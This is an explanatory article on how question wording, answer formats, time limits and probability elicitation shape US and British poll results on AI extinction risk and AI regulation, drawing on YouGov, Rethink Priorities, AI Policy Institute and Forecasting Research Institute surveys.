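In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", together with other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent people in AI research and industry signed it. On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement, and also whether they supported or opposed it. Two other polls asked only about agreement.

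| Poll, 2023 | Answer format | In favour | Against | Took no side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June | Agree or disagree | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| Rethink Priorities, June | Support or oppose | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| YouGov, June | Agree or disagree | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July (voters) | Agree or disagree | 70% | 11% | 19% |

The one-point difference between 59% and 58% doesn't show that acquiescence had little effect. Rethink Priorities gave people the same one-sided statement in both formats, so someone inclined to say yes could agree with it and then support it. The same people also answered both questions, and some of them probably matched their second answer to their first. Rethink Priorities randomized which question came first and which end of the scale appeared first, which was good practice but doesn't solve either problem. A test of acquiescence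 would need another group to read an opposing statement, for instance that governments should deal with pandemics and nuclear war before they spend time on extinction from AI.

The comparison shows a small effect of the verb. Opposition was 4 points lower than disagreement, and the share choosing a neutral answer rose from 12% to 18%. Some people apparently thought the statement was wrong but did not want to oppose it.

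Acquiescence inflates agreement, but disagreement with a lone statement is also easy to misread. Saris and colleagues give the example of a man who disagrees with "I like my wife" because he loves her. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a new sample explained their answers to the extinction statement. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought AI was not a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and some who rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction still wanted it carefully monitored.

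So the 26% who disagreed in June were not all opposed to reducing the risks of AI. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed might not support policies that would make AI risk as high a priority as pandemics. The statement combines a claim about what AI could do with a ranking of the world's problems, but respondents can give only one answer.

### Preventing superintelligence and banning sentient AI

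In September 2023 YouGov asked 1,118 US voters about superintelligence for the AI Policy Institute. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% agreed that regulation should aim to "actively prevent" it, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. But the article also describes the question as one about "the goal of delaying super intelligence", and its headline adds the word "ever". Someone who wants ten more years of safety research would accept a delay but not a permanent ban. The article doesn't report any drawback or counterargument in the question.

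If 17% of voters would have agreed with either side, as in the crime experiment, removing this acquiescence would lower agreement from 63% to 46%. That is less than a majority, but supporters would still outnumber opponents by almost three to one. To eliminate the lead, people who agreed out of habit would have to make up 47% of voters, or about 24% if all of them really opposed the policy.

The policy in the statement can matter as much as the format. *Polls and surveys*, a list from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives two other results from the institute. Voters supported "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" by 70% to 14%. They supported a more specific and more drastic proposal, an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, by only 49% to 20%.

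The AIMS survey found similar support for bans in 2023, with 63% of respondents supporting a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% a ban on sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). AIMS defined sentience for respondents, but not smarter-than-human intelligence. Another of its policy items read, "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". An item in this form gives no reason for or against the policy.

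That item also helps set an upper limit on the effect of acquiescence. In 2023 only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, so at most 38% could have agreed with every statement. Blanket agreement therefore can't explain at least 25 points of the support for banning smarter-than-human AI, or at least 31 points of the support for banning sentient AI. But people might still agree out of habit with proposals that sound sensible, and reject only those that sound odd.

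Two other AIMS results are harder to reconcile. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents in 2023 thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Yet PauseAI lists 71% support in AIMS for government regulation that slows development. So at least 22% of respondents supported such regulation without thinking that development was too fast. Some may have wanted regulation for other reasons and accepted that it would slow development. Others may have agreed because the item presented slowing down as a benefit or because agreeing was easy.

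Mentioning a policy's downside can greatly reduce support for it. In a January 2003 Pew Research Center survey, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did if it meant that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Poll questions about AI bans rarely mention a comparable downside, such as medical advances that a ban might delay. Adding the critics' case to YouGov's question about a pause lowered support by only one percentage point, but that case included no specific loss.

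### Choosing between two positions

Pollsters can avoid acquiescence by asking people to choose between opposing statements, so that neither "yes" nor "agree" is an answer. In AI polls, this hasn't always reduced support for caution. In a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, listed by AI Impacts, 62% of voters agreed that it "would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed" and 26% disagreed. When the same poll asked voters to choose between slowing down AI development and deployment and speeding them up, 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose speeding up.

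If acquiescence had been the main influence, support for slowing down should have been lower in the forced choice, but it was 10 points higher. However, the statements were not equivalent, since someone who wanted a modest slowdown could reject "stopped or significantly slowed" but choose "slow down". The forced choice also had no option for people satisfied with the current pace, who made up 30% of respondents in the AIMS survey. Many of them may have preferred a slowdown to an acceleration.

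The position on the other side matters too. These four polls all offered a cautious position and an alternative:

| Poll, 2023 | Cautious position | Share | Alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, March | A message in favour of slowing down | 56% | A message against slowing down | 35% |
| Ipsos, April | Unchecked development is the bigger risk | 75% | Regulation slowing development is the bigger risk | 21% |
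| AI Policy Institute, July | Slow down | 72% | Speed up | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, September | Err on the side of caution | 71% | Too much caution would sacrifice benefits | 29% |

The alternative did best in the poll by the progressive polling organization Data for Progress, which asked about arguments against slowing down. People content with the present pace could agree with those arguments but not with a call to speed up. The September question, described in AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, had no undecided respondents, which may also have raised the share for the alternative. Differences between the samples could explain some of the variation.

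Pollsters can also write a forced choice that favours one side. TIME reported a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible". The careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The fast option mentioned the chance to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, but no medical or economic benefit.

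### A ban that wins 63% or 21%

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest example of how much the alternative matters. It reports on an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026, that offered choices between three policies. One was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. Another was mandatory guardrails against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The third would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research had proved it safe.

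Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred guardrails to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. Supporters and opponents of the ban could each quote an accurate figure from this poll.

The institute describes its use of several framings as split-sample experiments. However, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists all the questions and results, reports a smaller number of respondents only for two questions about voting and party. Everyone therefore seems to have answered both questions that included the ban. If so, at least 42% of voters chose the ban in one question but not in the other. Their answers could be consistent, since a person can prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. For these voters, the 63% reflects opposition to having no regulation more than enthusiasm for a ban.

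Responses about data centres followed a similar pattern. Voters preferred banning new ones in their community to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to allow them.

The same poll also contained three lone statements, which makes it possible to compare formats, though not the same policy in each:

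| Format, June 2026 | Number of questions | In favour of the safety measure | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a lone statement | 3 | 82–86% | 6–8% |
| Support or oppose a proposal, after arguments from both sides | 8 | 55–71% | 13–26% |
| Choose between stricter and lighter oversight | 5 | 62–78% | 8–24% |

Even the least popular lone statement got more support than every proposal in the other two formats, perhaps partly because the statements were less demanding. One called for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, which few people would oppose unless they were told about its possible drawbacks. Another combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. To separate the effects of format and content, the institute could have shown the off-switch proposal to half the sample as a lone statement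 and to the other half with arguments from both sides.

The third statement was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". When it was presented by itself, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed, but only 21% preferred the temporary ban when guardrails were also an option. The two results are compatible because the guardrails also required companies to prevent AI from evading human control, so people who agreed with the statement could believe that guardrails would satisfy it.

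The AI Policy Institute wrote that it had paired most policies with their "strongest objection". But "no regulation" is a weak alternative to guardrails, and its description mentioned no benefit from leaving companies alone. The institute offered a stronger alternative when it asked whether safety reviews should be required or voluntary. Respondents preferred required reviews by 65% to 22%, a 43-point lead, compared with a 70-point lead for guardrails over no regulation.

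### Balanced scales

Psychologists often deal with acquiescence by combining statements that point in opposite directions. Two scales of attitudes to AI, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) and ATTARI-12, contain both favourable and unfavourable statements. Suppose a scale has six of each, and a person agrees with all twelve. After the researcher reverses the scores for the unfavourable statements, the person's average falls in the middle instead of at the positive end.

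Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements changes the average score more reliably than it reveals a person's opinion, since someone who tends to agree with every statement and someone with mixed feelings can get the same middling score. It also works only if the researcher combines responses to both kinds of statement into one score. GAAIS has separate scores for its favourable and unfavourable statements, so acquiescence can still affect each score.

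Respondents may also sincerely agree with statements on both sides. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. This resembles the crime result, except that both statements can be true here, and many AI researchers would accept both. Only 39.7% agreed that AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't, so respondents did not agree with everything.

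Adding "not" is a poor way to reverse a statement. Saris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made errors on 35% of true-or-false judgments about statements containing "not", and on 2% of those without it. In another, people took 1.7 seconds to answer a positive question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with a double negative. In Saris and colleagues' own Dutch surveys, agree–disagree items with "not" were less reliable than those without it. The statement about smarter-than-human AI has this problem as it stands, because a voter who disagrees that companies "should not" build it "until" they can control it has to work through a double negative.

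### Why pollsters keep one-sided statements

A pollster may want to know whether people accept a published statement as written. If Rethink Priorities had added an opposing argument or removed the reference to nuclear war, it would not have measured agreement with the signed statement. Its follow-up found that the comparison with nuclear war was one of the main reasons people disagreed.

Researchers also keep agree–disagree statements so that they can track trends. Anthis and colleagues designed AIMS to repeat the same questions over several years, and chose wording that would stay relevant as AI changed. If they had switched to a forced choice in 2023, they couldn't have told a change in opinion from a change in format. One-sided items are also shorter, and respondents can use a single agree–disagree scale for a long list of them.

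Critics reply that a pollster can repeat a flawed question for years and get a consistent series of inflated figures. Langer Research, a polling firm, includes acquiescence among the errors that can turn survey answers into "manufactured data". Saris and colleagues recommend asking directly about the matter of interest, which gave more reliable answers in their surveys than agree–disagree items did. For example, a pollster can ask how important AI policy is to people, with answers from "not important at all" to "extremely important", instead of asking whether they agree that it is very important to them. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes a similar comparison, in which people rated how well statements such as "I consider myself a leader" described them. Average scores were lower than on an agree–disagree scale for half of the positive statements, and fewer people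 gave the same answer repeatedly.

The critics' concern is greater when the pollster wants a particular result. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* described the institute's core mission as demonstrating that the public has "valid concerns about the future of AI". This mission doesn't make the institute's figures wrong, and its 2026 report included the forced-choice question in which a ban lost. But it does give the institute a reason to put the 82% in a headline and the 21% further down.

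A pollster can continue a trend and test its wording in the same survey by giving half the sample the old statement and the other half a choice between that statement and a serious alternative. The first half would continue the series with a wider margin of error, and the difference between the halves would show how much the results depended on the one-sided format. Some polls from autumn 2026 at least mention a drawback, by asking whether people support safety measures even if they slow development.

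## Extinction by when, and how bad

Unless the pollster specifies, respondents asked about extinction have to decide what period to think about, how probable "likely" is, and whether a terrible but remote outcome counts as a concern. In April 2023, YouGov and Rethink Priorities both asked Americans how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. The share calling it likely was 44% in one poll and as low as 9% in the other.

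### With and without a time limit

YouGov asked 1,000 respondents how likely it was that AI would end the human race, without setting a time limit. Of these, 17% thought it very likely, 27% somewhat likely and 10% impossible. Rethink Priorities pointed out that some of them may have been thinking of the very distant future. It asked its own respondents about the next 10 years and the next 50, and their most common answer was "not at all likely".

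| Poll, April 2023 | Time limit | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | None | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities | 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | 10 years | Moderately likely or more | 9% |

Only the difference between 9% and 22% shows the effect of the time limit alone, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. The questions behind the 22% and the 44% differed in both time limit and scale. Someone who saw a small but real chance of extinction could tell Rethink Priorities it was "slightly likely", which didn't count towards the 22%. In YouGov's poll, the same person might have chosen "somewhat likely", which did count towards the 44%. If everyone who told YouGov "somewhat" had meant "slightly", the figure to compare with the 22% would be the 17% who said "very likely". Either the answer options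 or the lack of a time limit in YouGov's question could therefore explain the gap on its own.

YouGov's other questions give better evidence that the time limit mattered. Before mentioning any cause, it asked how likely humanity was to end within various periods. 18% thought this at least somewhat likely within a decade, and 51% within a millennium. Since 44% later said that AI was likely to end humanity, at least 26% of respondents believed this without having said that humanity was likely to end within ten years. (Some of them may have been unsure about the next decade, as 16% of respondents were.)

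Even a small risk adds up over a long period. If the chance of extinction in each decade is *r* and never changes, the chance over *n* decades is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Suppose someone puts *r* at 2% per decade. The chance of extinction is then 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, over 50 years and 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, over a thousand years. This person could sincerely tell Rethink Priorities that extinction was only slightly likely within either of the periods it asked about, and tell YouGov that it was very likely.

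Asking the same people about both periods can let their first answer influence their second. Extinction within 10 years is also extinction within 50, so a consistent person can't rate the longer period as less likely. People who noticed that only the number of years had changed may also have felt they ought to change their answer, which would widen the gap. Anchoring on the first answer would narrow it. A pollster could avoid both problems by splitting a sample between versions with 10 years, 50 years and no limit, and giving everyone the same answer options. With 1,000 people per version, the margin of error on each comparison would be 3 or 4 points.

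Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people were hiding their views, since respondents might fear seeming unhinged if they predicted extinction or naive if they dismissed it. It asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The mean guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents had said they thought this themselves. People may have slightly understated their own belief or overestimated how alarmed others were.

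### Concerned or worried

In both of YouGov's April 2023 polls, 46% were concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In the first, YouGov (2023) asked everyone, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In the second, it first let people say that this was impossible, then asked only the rest how concerned they were. The filter could hardly have lowered the total, because few people who think an event is impossible would say they were concerned about it.

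Rethink Priorities suggested that people who say they are "concerned" might mean that they think the outcome is probable, that they think it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it.

YouGov's second survey asked how likely nine possible causes of human extinction were and how concerned respondents were about each. The results suggest that neither probability nor severity alone explains concern. If "concerned" only meant "likely", the two questions should have produced similar shares for every cause. They did for AI (44% likely, 46% concerned), but 62% thought an act of God was likely to wipe out humanity and only 42% were concerned about it. If "concerned" only meant "terrible", all nine causes should have scored about the same, since each would end the human race, but concern ranged from 25% for an alien invasion to 66% for nuclear weapons.

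Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. Before the survey mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. At least 23% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but hadn't been concerned about extinction at all. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. Some people may instead have been expressing dread of nuclear weapons, whether or not they expected them to kill everyone. The general question also came first, so people had spent less time thinking about extinction when they answered it.

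Age differences don't help much in separating the meanings. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about human extinction, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The shares who thought it likely within a decade were 30% and 13%. YouGov noted that the gap in concern was larger, which suggests that older people differ in more than their expectations. But the evidence for this is weak, because the younger group's share was a little over twice the older group's on both questions.

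To measure anxiety more directly, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on them and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Extinction is only one possible negative effect, so if the two questions measured the same thing, worry should have been at least as common as concern about extinction, but it was 28% compared with 46%. The reference to daily life probably explains much of the gap, since people can consider a danger serious and rarely think about it. But "somewhat concerned" may also be easier to choose than "a fair amount", and the samples came from different panels. Rethink Priorities had no comparable figures for other issues, so the 72% isn't evidence that people worried less about AI than about, say, war.

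Asking about priorities is an even stricter test of concern. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% did both, so most of those who prioritized AI had other reasons. The "don't care" in the title is too strong, because a voter who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, would count as not caring.

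### One cause among many

In the same April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI, 8% a pandemic and 42% nuclear war. Because people could choose only one cause, a danger that everyone ranked second would have scored 0%. The 4% is therefore consistent with the 22% who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. At least 18% held that view but thought another cause more likely.

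AI's share rises when respondents can select more than one cause. In August 2025 YouGov listed eleven causes and asked 1,128 adult citizens to select up to three. Sixteen percent selected "robots / artificial intelligence", well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and about level with a volcano or tsunami (15%).

Pollsters can also ask people to name possible causes of extinction themselves. In July and August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. It used an AI model to sort the answers into categories, and people checked the results. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. Rethink Priorities cites similar research by the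 Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI as a possible cause of extinction by 2100.

When YouGov gave British people a list of causes in 2023, 17% picked AI, almost twice as many as named it unprompted. The list's true effect is probably larger, because YouGov's respondents picked about two causes on average, while nearly everyone who wrote their own answers gave three. AI therefore made up about one in twelve of the choices from the list, but only about one in thirty-three of the unprompted answers. The list did not raise the figure for every cause, since 38% picked climate change from it, compared with 58% who named it unprompted.

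Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list makes it respectable. The 100-year limit could also have discouraged some people from naming AI. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two formats, and the polls were about a year apart.

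Limiting people's choices can also distort comparisons between groups. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. That gap could be chance, but Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when about 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans called AI the most likely cause. Democrats may choose AI less often because so many of them choose climate change, which 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked in the 2025 poll. But when YouGov asked in early 2026 how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without making them choose among dangers, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans.

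### The same question from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has repeatedly used the same wording to ask about concern that AI will end the human race, so researchers can track opinion over time.

| Date | Number asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
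| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023) and the 2024 one from MarketingProfs. YouGov found that concern rose again between March and June 2025 and was back at about its original level by spring 2026. The 9-point rise from the end of 2024 has a margin of error of about 5 points after allowing for weighting, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The wording can't explain the rise either, although the questions asked earlier in each survey differed.

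A total can also stay steady while opinions shift within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Both groups answered the same question each time, so its wording can't account for the new gap between them.

Questions about likelihood have given less consistent results because their wording has varied. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. That is almost twice the 27% that Jain reported eight months later for extinction. Jain's figure is for registered voters and YouGov's is for all adults, but that difference seems unlikely to account for 26 points. In September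 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten might well call that a moderate risk but not call the disaster likely.

### Extinction and lesser harms

In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov also asked about fifteen lesser harms on the same scale of concern, showing each respondent a random ten. Concern was higher for all fifteen than for extinction. It reached 81% for misleading deepfakes, 80% for a decline in human oversight of decisions and 76% for the replacement of jobs. The lowest figure was 65%, for the reinforcement of society's biases, which was still 20 points above extinction. Almost everyone would agree that extinction is worse than biased software, so most people must have considered how probable each harm was,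 or how close it felt.

Most of these harms are not milder versions of extinction, though, so the Yahoo News survey offers a better comparison. In that survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. If everyone who expected destruction also expected a loss of control, then more than four in five of those who expected a loss of control also expected destruction. Many respondents may see little difference between the two, or may not have considered them separately.

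| Comparison | Same survey? | More severe outcome | Less severe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025: likely | Yes | AI destroys humanity: 53% | AI escapes human control: 63% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026: concerned | Yes | A technology ends the human race: 41% | Technology's effect on misinformation: 84% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026: concerned | Yes | AI ends the human race: 45% | AI creates harmful weapons: 72% |
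| YouGov, April 2023, and Monmouth, January 2023: concerned or worried | No | AI will end the human race: 46% | AI could threaten humanity's existence: 55% |

The surveys in the last comparison differ in more than the severity of the outcome. Monmouth asked about a threat that AI *could* pose to humanity's existence, which is less severe than extinction, whereas YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will* end the human race. Monmouth also interviewed by telephone and had described computers that think for themselves. Any of these differences could account for the 9-point gap.

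A more severe outcome can even draw a higher percentage than a milder one. Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 73% were concerned that future systems could potentially threaten human survival. Respondents can be concerned about a remote possibility without predicting it, and can expect AI to be useful in the meantime. Also in September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harm to people could mean anything from a single victim to all of humanity.

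### What a time limit settles

If a question sets a time limit, respondents know which years to consider. The limit separates people who expect a catastrophe soon from those who think that humanity must end someday and that AI is as likely a cause as any other. Without a limit, both groups can truthfully answer "likely", although only the first would see a reason to act this year.

Even with a time limit, respondents have to decide for themselves how probable "moderately likely" is, which is one reason some pollsters ask for a percentage instead. The time limit also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Someone who expects a dictator to use AI to build a deadly virus might or might not count that as extinction caused by AI.

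Pollsters who want to repeat the question also have to choose between a moving period, such as the next 10 years, and a fixed date, such as 2100. A person who expected AI to end humanity in 2040 would have told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that this was unlikely within 10 years. In 2031 the same person would call it likely, and the poll would record growing alarm although their forecast had not changed. With a fixed date, they would give the same answer both times. But the period would shrink with every survey, so someone who saw the same small risk in each decade would have reason to give a lower estimate every time.

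## Percentages against odds: the public's estimate of extinction risk

Asking for a number saves pollsters from guessing what respondents mean by "likely", but the answer can depend heavily on how they ask. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same group twice about the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2% the first time and 1 in 30 million the second.

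### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the participants were experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited through Prolific and largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. It asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause and from AI, as a percentage.

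The graduates' median estimates of extinction risk were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled wondering at first whether the institute had learned anything by asking the experts (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

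The institute then surveyed the same people again, this time showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
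|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government that accepted the first figure would make AI safety one of its main concerns, while one that accepted the second would give it less priority than lightning.

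The ratio between the two risk estimates changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second.

These ratios don't show how far a typical person moved. A median depends only on where the middle answer lies, so if 51 people in every 100 had cut their estimates to 1 in 15 million or less, the other 49 could have given the same answer both times. But a handful of extreme answers could not have produced this drop in the median, though they can shift an average. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) re-examined experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the low probability of each path to it. A small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of that effect. In the institute's second survey, at least half the answers were extremely low.

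### Three explanations

The institute changed the answer format and the examples people saw before answering at the same time. It also asked everyone for percentages first and odds later, rather than assigning people to a format at random. Being asked again may have affected the answers too, since someone who had answered 5% and then saw a list of rare events might have suspected that the researchers thought 5% was too high. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the odds format or of the examples.

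One explanation is that people anchored on the examples. A person who has just read about lightning and presidents has several very small numbers in mind, and may pick one near them. Karger said that when the institute later removed the lowest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been copying it, or they may have sincerely meant that the risk was as small as risks get, without really estimating it.

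Another possibility is that the first answers were too high, because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale from 0 to 100. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a tendency to overestimate the chance of rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. This happens partly because someone whose estimate should be near zero can err much further upwards than downwards.

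The same thing happens with quantities that researchers can check. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, reanalysed YouGov data in which people estimated the size of various groups. Atheists made up 3% of the population, but the average guess was 33% and the median 28%. Gay and lesbian people also made up 3%, but the average guess was 30% and the median 24%.

Those guesses were about ten times too high. If the graduates' 2% was inflated by the same factor, the corrected figure would be 0.2%, or 1 in 500, still 60,000 times the later estimate. The inflation could be greater for smaller probabilities, but the graduates could evidently write small percentages, since their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030, which they also gave as a percentage, was 0.001%.

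Karger favoured a third explanation, that most people have little feel for small probabilities. Someone who wants to express a low chance may not distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. If he is right, many of the graduates meant "unlikely" both times and took the size of the number from the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that odds would produce smaller numbers even without examples, because people usually see odds in connection with lotteries, and percentages in connection with things like elections, where the chances are seldom tiny.

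It is tempting to treat the second answer as the more considered one, but another poll fits the first answer better. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a millennium. Suppose that "somewhat likely" means a chance of at least one half and that the risk is the same every year. The chance by 2100 would then be at least

1 − 0.5^(77/1000) ≈ 5%

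which matches the graduates' first median. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would come to only about 1 in 1.2 million over a thousand years, and hardly anyone would call that likely. This is weak evidence, because the two surveys asked different people and many of YouGov's respondents may have used "somewhat likely" for a chance well below one half. They may also have had as little feel for a thousand years as the graduates had for one in a million.

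### An experiment that would separate them

Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the examples or the format mattered more, and one proposed a test. One group would see rare events described in percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning. Another would see fairly common events described as odds, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The first group should give lower estimates of extinction if anchoring on the examples mattered more, and the second group should if the odds format did.

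A fuller version would randomly assign people to six groups. Half would answer in percentages and half in odds, and within each half a third would see rare events, a third common ones and a third none. Each person would answer only once, so no earlier estimate could influence the answer.

The institute's original sample of 912 people would have been large enough, even when split into six groups of 152. It is natural to average such answers on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, because otherwise the few largest answers would dominate the average. If answers within a group had a standard deviation of three steps, or a factor of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be a factor of about five, far smaller than the effect to be explained, which is a factor of 600,000 or more. Answers of 0% would have to be counted separately, because "1 in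 X" has no equivalent.

If both the format and the examples made a large difference, that would suggest people had no firm number in mind. Researchers could check this by also asking about risks with known rates, such as death by lightning. If the format matters because people have a weak grasp of small numbers, those who judge the known risks well should be less affected by it. It would also help to show respondents what their answers imply and let them revise. For example, researchers could tell someone who said 2% that this makes extinction from AI 6,000 times as likely as dying from lightning.

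### Better questions about rare events

Karger described a larger experiment in progress in 2024, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about low probabilities. It uses questions with known answers, so researchers can tell which format makes people more accurate, not only which raises or lowers their answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested some formats did better than others, though Karger was unsure whether this would hold up.

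Karger demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate higher and more accurate, so an example can inform people as well as anchor them. Extinction has no known rate, though, so no one can check whether the lightning figure improved the graduates' estimates.

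When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect may be smaller for them, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. Some superforecasters also gave extremely small numbers without being prompted by a list of rare events. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

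The tournament's background material on AI may still have anchored participants, since it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one among graduates would divide an estimate by 600, turning the experts' 3% into 0.005%.

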